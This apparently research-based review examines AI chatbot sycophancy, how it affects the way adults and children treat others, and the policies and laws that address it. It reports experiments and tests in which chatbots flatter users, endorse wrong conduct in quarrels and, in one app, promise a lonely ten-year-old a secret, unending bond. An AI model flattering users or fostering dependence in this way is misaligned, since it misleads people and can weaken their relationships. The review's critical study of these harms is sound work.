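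The largest of them comes from KORA, a project that tests AI models for child safety. Herlin explains in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that KORA tested each model once as normal and once after telling it it was talking to a child of a specific age. Every model did better when told the age, by an average of 26 points. The gain was 14 points for psychological and emotional safety, the category that includes sycophancy.

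This is weak evidence that models flatter a user identified as a child less, because the category also covers frightening content, poor handling of mental health problems, emotional manipulation and attachment to the AI, and Herlin gives no separate figure for sycophancy. KORA's list of risks defines sycophancy as putting "agreeableness over truth or safety" and so reinforcing a child's misconceptions, errors or unsafe impulses. A chatbot that approved of shutting a friend out of a fort might pass, because the girl would be in no danger and might have no facts wrong.

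Other research suggests the opposite. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) covers 1,200 conversations between AI models and simulated children of different ages. Safety scores fell by up to 11.5% with the youngest, but they combine nine kinds of safety, so they don't show whether flattery increased. Both results can also be true, since a model may do worse with younger users and still improve when told their age.

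Telling a model the user's age may not be enough to make its answers suitable. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) added notes such as "user is a teen" or "user is thirteen" to requests for recommendations. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, gave more unsuitable answers to plainly worded requests than to ones containing words such as "explicit" or "vulgar". It seems to have relied on these warning words more than on the user's age. A child's account of a quarrel rarely contains such words.

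Some newer tests cover related risks. *CAREBench* (2026) includes replies that deepen a minor's emotional reliance on an AI instead of directing them to a parent, friend or crisis service. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model plays a child aged 7 to 11 who may be confused, embarrassed or under pressure from friends. Neither test compares how much a model flatters children with how much it flatters adults.

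Studies of other user characteristics have produced mixed results. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* reports no significant effect of gender or political views on agreement, but Klem and Peters cite a study in which models were particularly sycophantic towards users presented as Hispanic. Age could plausibly matter too. A model might become more careful with a child, or it might gush, like the Dutch adults who used more superlatives for children with low self-esteem.

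Apps differ a great deal in how they treat children. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* describes a test of 11 apps in which an AI model played children aged 10 to 12 and 13 to 17. An AI judge gave failing grades to 47% of the 1,144 conversations. One app told a lonely ten-year-old, "I'd choose you every day. No judging, no leaving, ever." Apps that resisted flattering the child tended to be the safest overall, and no other behaviour KORA examined predicted safety as well. Part of that link may exist because the overall score counts flattery as a risk, and the sample of 11 apps is small. KORA also points out that no real children took part and that the conversations were short.

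### What companies promise

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, says they should not be sycophantic with users of any age. In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17. The models should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage offline relationships and support, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be clear about what the AI can and cannot do. The principle on offline relationships and support is directly relevant to dependence. None of the four deals with a teenager who is in the wrong and wants to hear otherwise, so that case falls under the general rule against sycophancy.

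Other companies have limited access instead. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Anthropic has required users of its Claude app to be adults. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

A limit like this works only if the company knows who is using the app. In KORA's test of apps, Character.AI's product promised a simulated ten-year-old a secret bond that would never end. KORA used each app in its default mode and set it up for a child only if sign-up required it, so we can learn little from the result about accounts that give a child's true age. But a ten-year-old can skip a setting or enter a false birthday. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. This might help if the estimates are good,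 because Herlin found that models improved a lot once the user was identified as a child.

These rules are promises that companies can change. Newer models also don't always score higher. Herlin reports that OpenAI's models gained nearly 40 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but that GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2. Across all 32 models, the average score for avoiding unhealthy attachment to the AI was only 27%.

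### What enacted laws require

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Operators must also have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. The reminders may reduce dependence a little, but none of these rules prevents a chatbot from telling a child that she was right in every quarrel.

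New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a procedure for dealing with signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and regular reminders that the companion is not human. The law covers users of all ages.

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in a way that materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. In principle, a companion that used flattery to isolate a lonely child could break this rule. The rule would be much harder to apply to everyday agreement, because each reply has so little effect and nobody has shown what the cumulative effect is.

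In Britain, some AI companions fall outside the Online Safety Act. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, a chatbot is exempt if it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. A companion app that only talks with its user could meet all three conditions.

### California's vetoed bill on validation

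In 2025, California's legislature passed AB 1064, the proposal that dealt most directly with agreement, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, on the same day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child if the chatbot was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, engaging in sexual conversations, and putting validation of the user's beliefs, preferences or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety.

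"Validation" in this clause seems to mean endorsing what the child believes or wants, rather than just acknowledging a feeling. A companion could therefore have told a boy that his anger was understandable, but it could not have called a dangerous diet a good idea because he wanted to hear that.

Newsom objected that the restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from using such products altogether. The clause on validation could have had this effect, because every model that Klem and Peters tested could be sycophantic at least some of the time, and a company would have struggled to show that its companion was not foreseeably capable of it. A rule that set a maximum rate of sycophancy on an agreed test would be easier to meet, but somebody would have to choose the test, and the conflicting rankings of Gemini show that results can depend heavily on which test is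 used.

The clause would also have missed much social sycophancy. The fort story involves no danger, and the only factual claim a chatbot could get wrong is that the boy always wrecks things. A reply that simply approved of sending him away would put validation ahead of fairness to another child, and the bill did not mention fairness.

### Other proposals, and Ofcom's paper

Other proposals focus on who may use companions. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in the US Congress in October 2025, would bar minors from AI companions and require companies to check ages. The *Summary of evidence document* (2026) from DSIT, the British technology department, records that the British government has consulted on age restrictions for AI chatbots, among other measures.

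It is difficult to define which chatbots an age limit should cover when children use general chatbots for company. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality* argues that a rule covering only features designed for sexually explicit interaction could leave out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, although people can become emotionally dependent on those too. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, written for a legislative commission in Virginia, rejects the distinction between companions and general chatbots as a basis for policy. It attributes the risks to the underlying technology and to design features, including sycophancy.

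A rule about design could cover the 15-year-old who kept asking ChatGPT about his chemistry test, while a ban on companions might not. But an age limit is easier to enforce than a rule against chatbots agreeing too much. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, wrote that no regulator had issued guidance on sycophancy as a separate risk. The British government lists sycophancy as a concern in its product-safety guidance for education, but a companion that a child uses at home is not a school product.

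The regulator Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy*, a discussion paper on AI companions, on 24 November 2026. Children of the Digital Age reports that the paper identifies excessive agreement as a risk. A discussion paper places no duties on companies, and Ofcom can act only on harms that the Online Safety Act covers. Only the government and Parliament could extend Ofcom's powers.

On the same day, Ofcom released a survey, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). The survey covered 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Of the children who used chatbots, 9% said they did so for company or to have someone to talk to. Sources differ on which ages the main figure covers. Children of the Digital Age writes that 81% of internet users aged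 8 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months, while Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the same percentage for those aged 11 to 17.

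## What does an agreeable chatbot do to the way adults treat other people?

A chatbot that approves of nearly everything its users do will not change how they treat others if they ignore its approval. To find out whether users ignore it, researchers have had adults discuss personal problems with an AI and then asked them about the other people involved. The results may not carry over to children.

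Most of the evidence comes from two sets of experiments whose results are hard to reconcile. In the first, people who received approval from a chatbot were more certain that they had been right in a quarrel and less willing to make up. In the second, people were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with others after three weeks of approval, but an additional experiment found no sign that an approving chatbot made people blame the other person more.

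### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, whose average age was 38. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels. These came from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had approved of the writer's conduct. Without knowing the forum's verdict, each participant read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct, and wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their own behaviour.

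In the third experiment, people recalled a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot in a live eight-turn conversation. One version of the chatbot approved of users' conduct about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the other disapproved.

The table shows how people who received approval differed from people who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt "in the right" | Willingness to repair |
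|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply presented as from an AI or a person | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

The percentages are harder to interpret than the points because they depend on where the scale starts. If the scale had run from 0 to 6, the same answers in the live chat would have produced a rise of about 33% instead of 25%. In points, feeling in the right averaged about 4.2 after disapproval and 5.2 after approval. Willingness to repair averaged about 4.9 after disapproval and 4.4 after approval. So even people who were told they had done nothing wrong were, on average, slightly more willing than unwilling to make amends.

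Judging from the published confidence intervals, approval in the live chat made people feel more in the right than disapproval did, by roughly 0.6 standard deviations, and less willing to make up, by roughly 0.25. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who received approval would feel more in the right about two times in three. The one who received disapproval would be more willing to make up about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

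The effects were larger for imagined quarrels than for real ones, perhaps because someone who has only read a short description has little else to judge the chatbot's reply by. A man who has been arguing with his brother for a month already has an opinion, and may have discussed the argument with his wife. The live chat is therefore the better guide to what happens when people consult a chatbot about their own lives.

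Cheng and colleagues also looked at the messages participants wrote to the other person. People apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the messages written after disapproval, but only 50% of those written after approval. Writing a message is closer to real conduct than giving a rating, although writing an apology for an experiment is much easier than delivering one. Nobody followed up with the participants to see whether they made up with anyone.

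The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. In the fort example, a chatbot that talks only about the girl's right to set limits gives her nothing new to consider about her friend. Leaving out the other person's view could explain why approval made people less willing to repair a relationship, but the analysis was exploratory, and the experiments did not compare replies that gave the same verdict but said different amounts about the other person.

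### Tone, disclosure and trust

In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, informal style and others in a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it did not significantly change the effect of approval. This supports the distinction between showing warmth and approving of an act, and it suggests that a company could make its chatbot colder without reducing the harm from approval.

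In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, though an AI wrote all the replies. Participants who were told it came from a person trusted the source more and thought the reply was better, but approval influenced both groups about equally.

That result is discouraging for laws such as those in California and New York that rely partly on telling people they are talking to a machine. People may need to know this for other reasons, but knowing it doesn't seem to protect them from flattery. The experiment tested a label on a single written reply, though, and repeated reminders during months of use might work differently.

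Approval had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. Participants often described the agreeable chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even though the chatbots had only sided with them. People may allow for a friend's loyalty when the friend supports them, but accept the same support from a chatbot as impartial if they think it has no reason to take sides.

People also liked the agreeable replies better. In the first experiment and the live chat, they were about 13% more willing to return to the adviser after receiving approval, and they rated its competence and integrity 6 to 9% higher.

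### Approval compared with what?

None of the three experiments included a neutral adviser, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from approval. In the live chat, people rated themselves at 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. If they would have given 5.2 without talking to anyone, disapproval caused the whole difference by making them doubt themselves. If they would have given 4.2, approval caused it. Approval and disapproval may also have each contributed.

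Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They had tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. A chatbot that responds to a user's account of a quarrel without criticism may seem to accept that account.

In May 2026, a partly overlapping team released a set of experiments that did include neutral replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, report five studies with 3,075 American adults. They used hidden instructions to make one model, a late-2024 version of GPT-4o, respond in three styles:

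- The agreeable AI supported the user's views and reasoning.
- The neutral AI set out several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. A second pass by the model removed any approving language that had slipped in.
- The challenging AI questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments. Its instructions included an invented exchange in which the user had asked it to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning.

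Suppose a woman is angry that her sister missed her birthday dinner. The agreeable AI might tell her she has every reason to stop calling. The neutral one might describe how each sister could see the matter, and the challenging one might ask whether one missed dinner proves that her sister doesn't care.

Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three styles the same instructions about tone. They call the first style sycophantic, but it supported users whether or not they deserved it, so some of its agreement would not count as sycophancy under a stricter definition that covers only undeserved support.

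### What people want from an AI, and what they get

In the first study, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a personal problem and rate how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. People rated understanding and care as much more important from a person than from an AI (a difference of 0.77 standard deviations). They also rated recognition of their strengths (0.64) and, to a lesser extent, gaining confidence about what to do (0.29) as more important from a person. Their ratings of practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly between the two sources.

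In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with either the agreeable or the neutral AI. The agreeable one scored higher for understanding and care (by 0.54 standard deviations), for recognising their strengths (0.73) and for giving them confidence (0.39). Its practical advice did not seem significantly better. So people mainly got from it what they had said they wanted from friends and family.

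In the third study, 592 participants each named a friend, relative or partner they would normally consult, discussed a problem with one of the two AIs, and then predicted how a conversation about it with that person would go. Those who had talked to the agreeable AI expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (0.18 standard deviations) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). Both differences were a little larger when the person they had named was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

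These are predictions that nobody checked against a real conversation. Feeling that one has talked enough may be good if the problem was small. It is more worrying after a quarrel, because the person no longer feels a need to talk to a friend, who might have taken the other side.

### Three weeks of advice

In the fourth study, which was much longer, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to the agreeable AI, the neutral AI, the challenging AI or no AI. The participants were chosen to match the American population in age, gender and ethnicity. Those in the three AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about relationships, careers, habits and similar subjects. The AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. The group without AI only answered questions at the beginning and end.

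The table compares the agreeable AI with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| More inclined to ask the AI for advice, relative to friends and family | 0.19 | Yes |
| Less satisfied with social interactions | 0.20 | Yes |
| Smaller gap between feeling understood by people and by the AI | 0.25 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 | No |
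| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 | No |

People rated how inclined they were to ask friends or family and how inclined they were to ask the AI, on a seven-point scale. The agreeable AI narrowed the gap between the two ratings by 0.37 points. If we picked one person at random from each group, there would be about a 55% chance that the one who had used the agreeable AI leaned further towards asking the AI rather than friends or family.

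The difference in satisfaction was about as small. People who had used the agreeable AI rated their social interactions at an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral AI. That is about the gap you would get if one person in five had given a rating one point lower. Both averages were well above the midpoint of 4. No one would notice a difference this small in a single friendship, but it could matter if it lasted and many millions of people used such systems.

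The results that showed no effect matter at least as much for the worry about social life. People who used the agreeable AI did not spend less time with others, feel less understood by them, or become less ready to accept that their own opinions might be wrong. Before the trial, Ibrahim and colleagues had named four main outcomes: feeling understood by people, humility, inflated self-regard, and preference for advice from the AI. Only the last showed a clear effect. Satisfaction with social interactions was a planned but exploratory measure. With this many outcomes, repeating the trial would be useful before anyone relies on a result of this size.

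The trial also gives little evidence that the harm builds up. The shift towards asking the AI for advice appeared early and then persisted. Over the weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the AI, particularly the agreeable one, but their other ratings after each conversation stayed flat or declined slightly. Three weeks is too short to show what would happen over a year, especially with a chatbot that remembers its user.

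Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that satisfaction fell because the AI came close to making participants feel as understood as the people in their lives did. The neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but in the agreeable group the difference was only 0.13 points. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction. But the researchers did not vary the gap separately, and someone disappointed with her friends for another reason might also rate the AI more favourably by comparison.

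The effects were not concentrated among people who had few social ties, were more agreeable or trusted AI more. This fits the live-chat experiments, in which demographic and personality differences mattered much less than whether the AI's replies were approving.

Evaluating an AI designed to challenge people requires comparing it with a neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues do not make this comparison directly; their main results compare each of these AIs with the agreeable one. They report no difference in how good people felt in general between the agreeable AI and either of the others. Three weeks of challenge therefore did not leave adults noticeably unhappier than three weeks of agreement, which is mildly encouraging.

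### Why the two sets of experiments seem to disagree

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether people became less satisfied with others because the agreeable AI had turned them against the people they discussed. In an additional study, 1,099 people each discussed a conflict in a single conversation. Compared with the neutral AI, the agreeable AI did not lead people to blame the other person more or make them worse at taking that person's perspective.

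This fits poorly with the first set of experiments. If approval makes people surer they were right and less willing to apologise, it should also shift some blame onto the other person. The study was probably large enough to detect such a shift. If half the participants used each AI, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, which is much smaller than the live chat's effect on how right people felt.

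The most likely explanation is that Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with neutrality. Perhaps most people already believe they were right when they come to a chatbot, so approval changes their views little, while disapproval makes some of them reconsider. This would explain why, in the three-week trial, people who used the agreeable AI were more certain of their views than those who used the challenging AI, but no more certain than those who used the neutral one.

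However, participants may not have seen the neutral AI as neutral. People in the earlier experiments often took neutral replies as approval. If that happened here, both groups received some approval, and comparing them would hide its effect. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing approving language, and participants in the three-week trial did rate the agreeable AI as more validating. But people who expect criticism and hear none may still feel that they did nothing wrong.

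The two teams also asked different questions. Blame and perspective-taking are related to feeling in the right and wanting to make up, but they aren't the same. A woman can feel justified in leaving a party without blaming her host, and she can understand why the host is upset but still refuse to apologise. An experiment that used all four measures with agreeable, neutral and disapproving replies, plus a group that talked to no one, would settle most of this.

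If the first explanation is correct, an agreeable chatbot mainly fails to help resolve a quarrel. Removing all of its flattery could then do little for people's willingness to apologise, because the improvement came from a chatbot that told them they were wrong. Myra Cheng told Stanford she worries that people will lose the skills they need in uncomfortable situations because AI makes it easy to avoid friction. A neutral chatbot would make avoiding it almost as easy. Neither set of experiments measured social skills, so this worry remains untested in adults too.

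### What people choose when they can compare

The last of the five studies tested whether people would still want an agreeable AI after trying the alternatives. The 500 participants each talked briefly about a personal problem with all three AIs, in random order and without labels, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The agreeable AI was the choice of 54.6% of participants, compared with about a third expected if people had no preference.

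People who chose the agreeable AI were more likely than others to say that it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging AI to say that it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often called its advice objective.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a chatbot's personality won't solve the problem. Their study supports this, with two reservations. Each conversation lasted only three turns, which gave people little time to find a challenge useful. And even after such brief contact, 45.4% of people chose one of the other two styles over the agreeable one.

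### Would a friend have been more honest?

The comparison with human advisers has also drawn criticism. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments show approval changing what people intend to do, but questions how to interpret the research. Meng's main objection, quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), is that highly rated online comments and expert answers may be a poor guide to how people respond to each other in ordinary life, where people also flatter each other.

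This is a reasonable objection to the claim that chatbots agree with users more than people do. It doesn't weaken the experiments on quarrels, because they compared one kind of reply with another. But how much an agreeable chatbot harms someone depends on whom they would otherwise have asked, just as it does for a child who might have told a loyal best friend instead.

In their reply, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers argue that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They had used the judgements of outsiders with no stake in the quarrel because many users see chatbots as neutral, and they got similar results with paid online workers in place of Reddit voters. They agree that nobody knows whether close friends would differ more or less from chatbots.

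Meng also warns that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and put people off. The researchers answer that a warm style did not account for the effects they found. That addresses only part of the problem, because in Ibrahim and colleagues' second study, people felt more understood by the AI that agreed with them, even though both AIs had the same instructions about tone. Developers can probably keep a chatbot warm while making it less approving, but adults may still like it less.

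### People who already use AI companions

The experiments assigned people to use a chatbot, mostly for short periods. Studies of people who chose to use AI companions cover longer use, but make it much harder to tell what causes what.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. About half the participants had used the service for more than a year, and 42% were aged 18 to 25. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their favourite chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The researchers also analysed conversations that 237 participants chose to share.

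Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, on a measure that combined life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, social support and belonging. The gap was about as large as the one between single people and those with partners. It also appeared when the researchers identified companionship use from people's descriptions of their chatbots or from conversations they shared. It was wider among people who used chatbots intensively or confided in them a great deal, but only when the researchers identified companionship use from people's stated main reason for using chatbots.

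People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and doing so did not seem to make up for the relationships they lacked. But the survey measured everything at one time, so Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether companionship with a chatbot makes people unhappy or unhappy people look for it. They also did not measure how much the chatbots agreed with users or how the users treated other people.

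Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) links intense use by people with small social networks to poor well-being, which the data don't support. In the published results, more intense use of chatbots in general was associated with higher well-being, and the association was somewhat stronger among people with small networks. Here too, happier people may have been more willing to say they were proud of using chatbots, which the survey used as one measure of intensity.

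*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that tracked adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Lonely people became more likely to seek company from chatbots, and this use may have made them lonelier. Following people over time can show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, but the researchers did not control who used a chatbot, so something else, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, could have caused both.

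The best evidence that chatbots displace contact with people comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks met more people in person, spent more time socialising and felt less lonely. Their loneliness was still lower two weeks after they resumed using AI. But the experiment had little to do with companionship or flattery, since 84.4% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity. Some explained that without it they had asked other people for help.

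The three-week trial compared an agreeable AI with a neutral one and found no difference in time spent with others. Zhao and colleagues compared using AI with not using it. Both results could be right if people see less of each other because a chatbot is quick and always available, whether or not it flatters them. In that case, a more critical chatbot might give people better advice about their quarrels and still leave them with fewer reasons to call a friend.

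## What is known about children and teenagers who use these systems?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an agreeable chatbot changes how children or teenagers treat other people. Researchers would need to give some participants an agreeable chatbot and others a less agreeable one, then observe how they got on with friends and family.

The closest work does not show how agreeable chatbots affect children's behaviour. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a simulation of students who consult a chatbot, with no real children involved. ADM+S Centre's *Enhancing primary years AI literacy and ethics* (2026) describes a pilot workshop in Australia to teach children aged six to nine about sycophancy, but does not report how they behaved afterwards. The children compared a voice chatbot designed to "always agree" with one designed to be "careful",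 and suggested how chatbots could respond better. Most research on children looks instead at whom they choose to ask for answers and what kind of chatbot they like.

### Whom young children ask about other people

In September 2026, Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two colleagues published a Swedish study in which children chose between ChatGPT and a parent. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026), a blog article, describes the study in detail. The researchers tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds at Uppsala University. Each child first chatted with ChatGPT's voice mode for about five minutes and saw what it could do. The child then chose whether ChatGPT or the parent should answer each of 21 questions. The parent waited in a nearby room and answered by phone. Neither the parent nor ChatGPT could hear when the child chose the other, so the child had little reason to worry about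 hurting the parent's feelings.

Seven questions were about facts, such as how far away the moon is. Seven were about the child's own life, such as the child's first word. The other seven, which the researchers called social inference questions, required the child to make sense of other people. One was what it means if someone looks at you a lot but doesn't say anything.

The researchers scored each type of question from −7, if the child always chose the parent, to +7, if the child always chose ChatGPT. The percentages in the table are based on the assumption that the score is the number of times the child chose ChatGPT minus the number of times they chose the parent.

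| Type of question | Score, age six | Chose ChatGPT | Score, age eight | Chose ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2.23 | 66% | 2.09 | 65% |
| Other people | 2.74 | 70% | 2.83 | 70% |
| The child's own life | −2.60 | 31% | −4.26 | 20% |

The small difference between questions about facts and questions about other people was not statistically significant. Astor and colleagues had expected children to prefer ChatGPT for facts and parents for personal questions, but had made no prediction for questions about other people. The children seem to have treated these questions, such as why someone stares, much like factual questions, such as one about the moon.

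A forced choice shows which of two sources a child prefers at that moment, but not how strongly, or whether the child would think of asking a chatbot at home, where a sister or a friend might be closer. The children had also just spent time getting to know ChatGPT, and a talking machine may have been more exciting than a mother they talk to every day. Nobody asked the children to explain their choices, and they all came from one university city.

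The study also provides little evidence about agreement. The researchers had told ChatGPT not to ask follow-up questions, so it could not have asked the girl with the fort what her friend did after she sent him away. Her question would also have fit two categories, since it concerns both another child's behaviour and her own life. One child in the study said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." A child who thinks this way might ask ChatGPT why people stare but ask her mother whether she had been unfair.

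When asked who knows the most about things, 51% of the children said the AI, 23% said their parent, and the rest said both knew the same amount. Only one of the 35 eight-year-olds said their parent. Yet 82% of all the children, and 94% of the eight-year-olds, said the AI could make mistakes. The older children therefore rated the AI more highly relative to their parents than the younger children did, even though they were more aware that it could be wrong.

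Other research also suggests that children's trust depends on the subject. By the age of seven, children say they prefer a smart device to their parents, teachers or friends for facts, according to the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026). *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, an older study of 80 children, found that seven- and eight-year-olds put more trust than four- and five-year-olds in a voice assistant for facts and in a human for personal information. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, a student project at the University of Michigan, children preferred to ask people about their health. They recognised that a chatbot was fast but thought it could not empathise.

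### Which teenagers prefer a friend-like chatbot

Which chatbot teenagers prefer is a separate question from whether they would choose a chatbot over a person. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, had 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, and one parent of each, read two short conversations between a student and a chatbot. In both, the student was upset because classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project.

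One chatbot talked like a friend and told the student, "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you." The other was supportive but openly artificial, and pointed out that AI doesn't experience feelings. Both encouraged the student to raise the matter with the group.

| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents (253) | Parents, choosing for their child (264) |
|---|---|---|
| Friend-like | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Openly artificial | 13.8% | 28.8% |
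| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

The percentages leave out 27 adolescents who did not want to talk to either chatbot and four who were unsure. If we count them, about 60% of all the adolescents preferred the friend-like chatbot.

Adolescents also rated the friend-like chatbot as more human-like, likeable and trustworthy than the openly artificial one. The largest difference was in emotional closeness, where the friend-like chatbot averaged 3.6 out of 5 and the other 2.8. For helpfulness, the averages were 4.3 and 3.9, a larger gap than the one in trust. Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two equally helpful, because the helpfulness gap was not significant in their adjusted analysis. Given the size of that gap, the claim that a company could make a chatbot openly artificial without making it seem less helpful needs better evidence.

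According to their parents, the adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot had somewhat worse family relationships than those who preferred the openly artificial one. They averaged 46.6 against 51.9 on a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a gap of about half a standard deviation. They also reported more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and more stress (55.8 against 51.6). Their relationships with other children were worse than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally, but not reliably worse than those of adolescents who preferred the artificial one. The groups did not clearly differ in depression or social isolation.

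These comparisons depend on only about 35 adolescents who preferred the openly artificial chatbot, and an average of 46.6 is not far below normal. Most adolescents liked the friend-like chatbot, including many with good relationships and little anxiety, so a preference for it is a poor way to identify a child in trouble.

Kim and colleagues wanted the chatbots to differ only in style, but the friend-like one also took the student's side more. The openly artificial chatbot gave the classmates the benefit of the doubt by suggesting that groups sometimes overlook good ideas unintentionally. The friend-like one didn't defend them and ended with "I've got your back no matter what happens." Some adolescents may have preferred it for its loyalty rather than its warmth. Neither chatbot questioned what the student had done, and the participants only read someone else's conversation, so we can't tell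 from the experiment how they would react if a chatbot disagreed with them.

### Ha and colleagues' two concerns

In June 2026, Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and four co-authors published an article about teenagers' relationships and AI in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*. Two of the authors were high school students. Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) explains the two risks they describe:

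- Relational displacement occurs when teenagers talk to an AI instead of other people. They may then avoid difficult conversations that would have taught them to handle conflict or see another person's point of view.
- Maladaptive relational learning occurs when teenagers form unrealistic expectations of relationships. A teenager who is used to immediate replies and constant validation may expect the same from a boyfriend or girlfriend, and take it badly when real people fall short.

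These are arguments about what could happen, although the university's headline uses the word "study". The supporting data are other organisations' surveys of how many teenagers use chatbots, and examples from students who met the researchers. Some students described teenagers seeking validation from a chatbot after arguing with a partner, and others described using AI for homework help instead of contacting a classmate.

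The examples make it plausible that displacement happens. The homework example suggests that it can happen without flattery, as it seems to have among the adults who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks. But examples like these can't show how common displacement is, or whether the teenagers became worse at handling conflict.

There is even less evidence for unrealistic expectations, because Ha and colleagues did not measure what teenagers expect of their friends or partners. *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness*, a theoretical paper, proposes that teenagers who rely on a conflict-free companion for long enough may come to see conflict-free acceptance as normal, and withdraw when friends and family don't provide it. This argument depends on companions removing all contradiction, which the tests on Reddit posts suggest is an exaggeration. Most of the American teenagers surveyed in 2025 also found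 conversations with AI companions less satisfying than those with real friends, which we would not expect if chatbots had already spoiled friendship for them.

Ha is now leading a study that could provide better evidence. Her team is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners, and will follow them for 18 months using data from their phones. Because both partners will take part, the researchers could compare their accounts of the same quarrel. They could also see whether heavy chatbot use came before or after trouble in the relationship, though something else might still have caused both.

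### Talking toys and smart speakers

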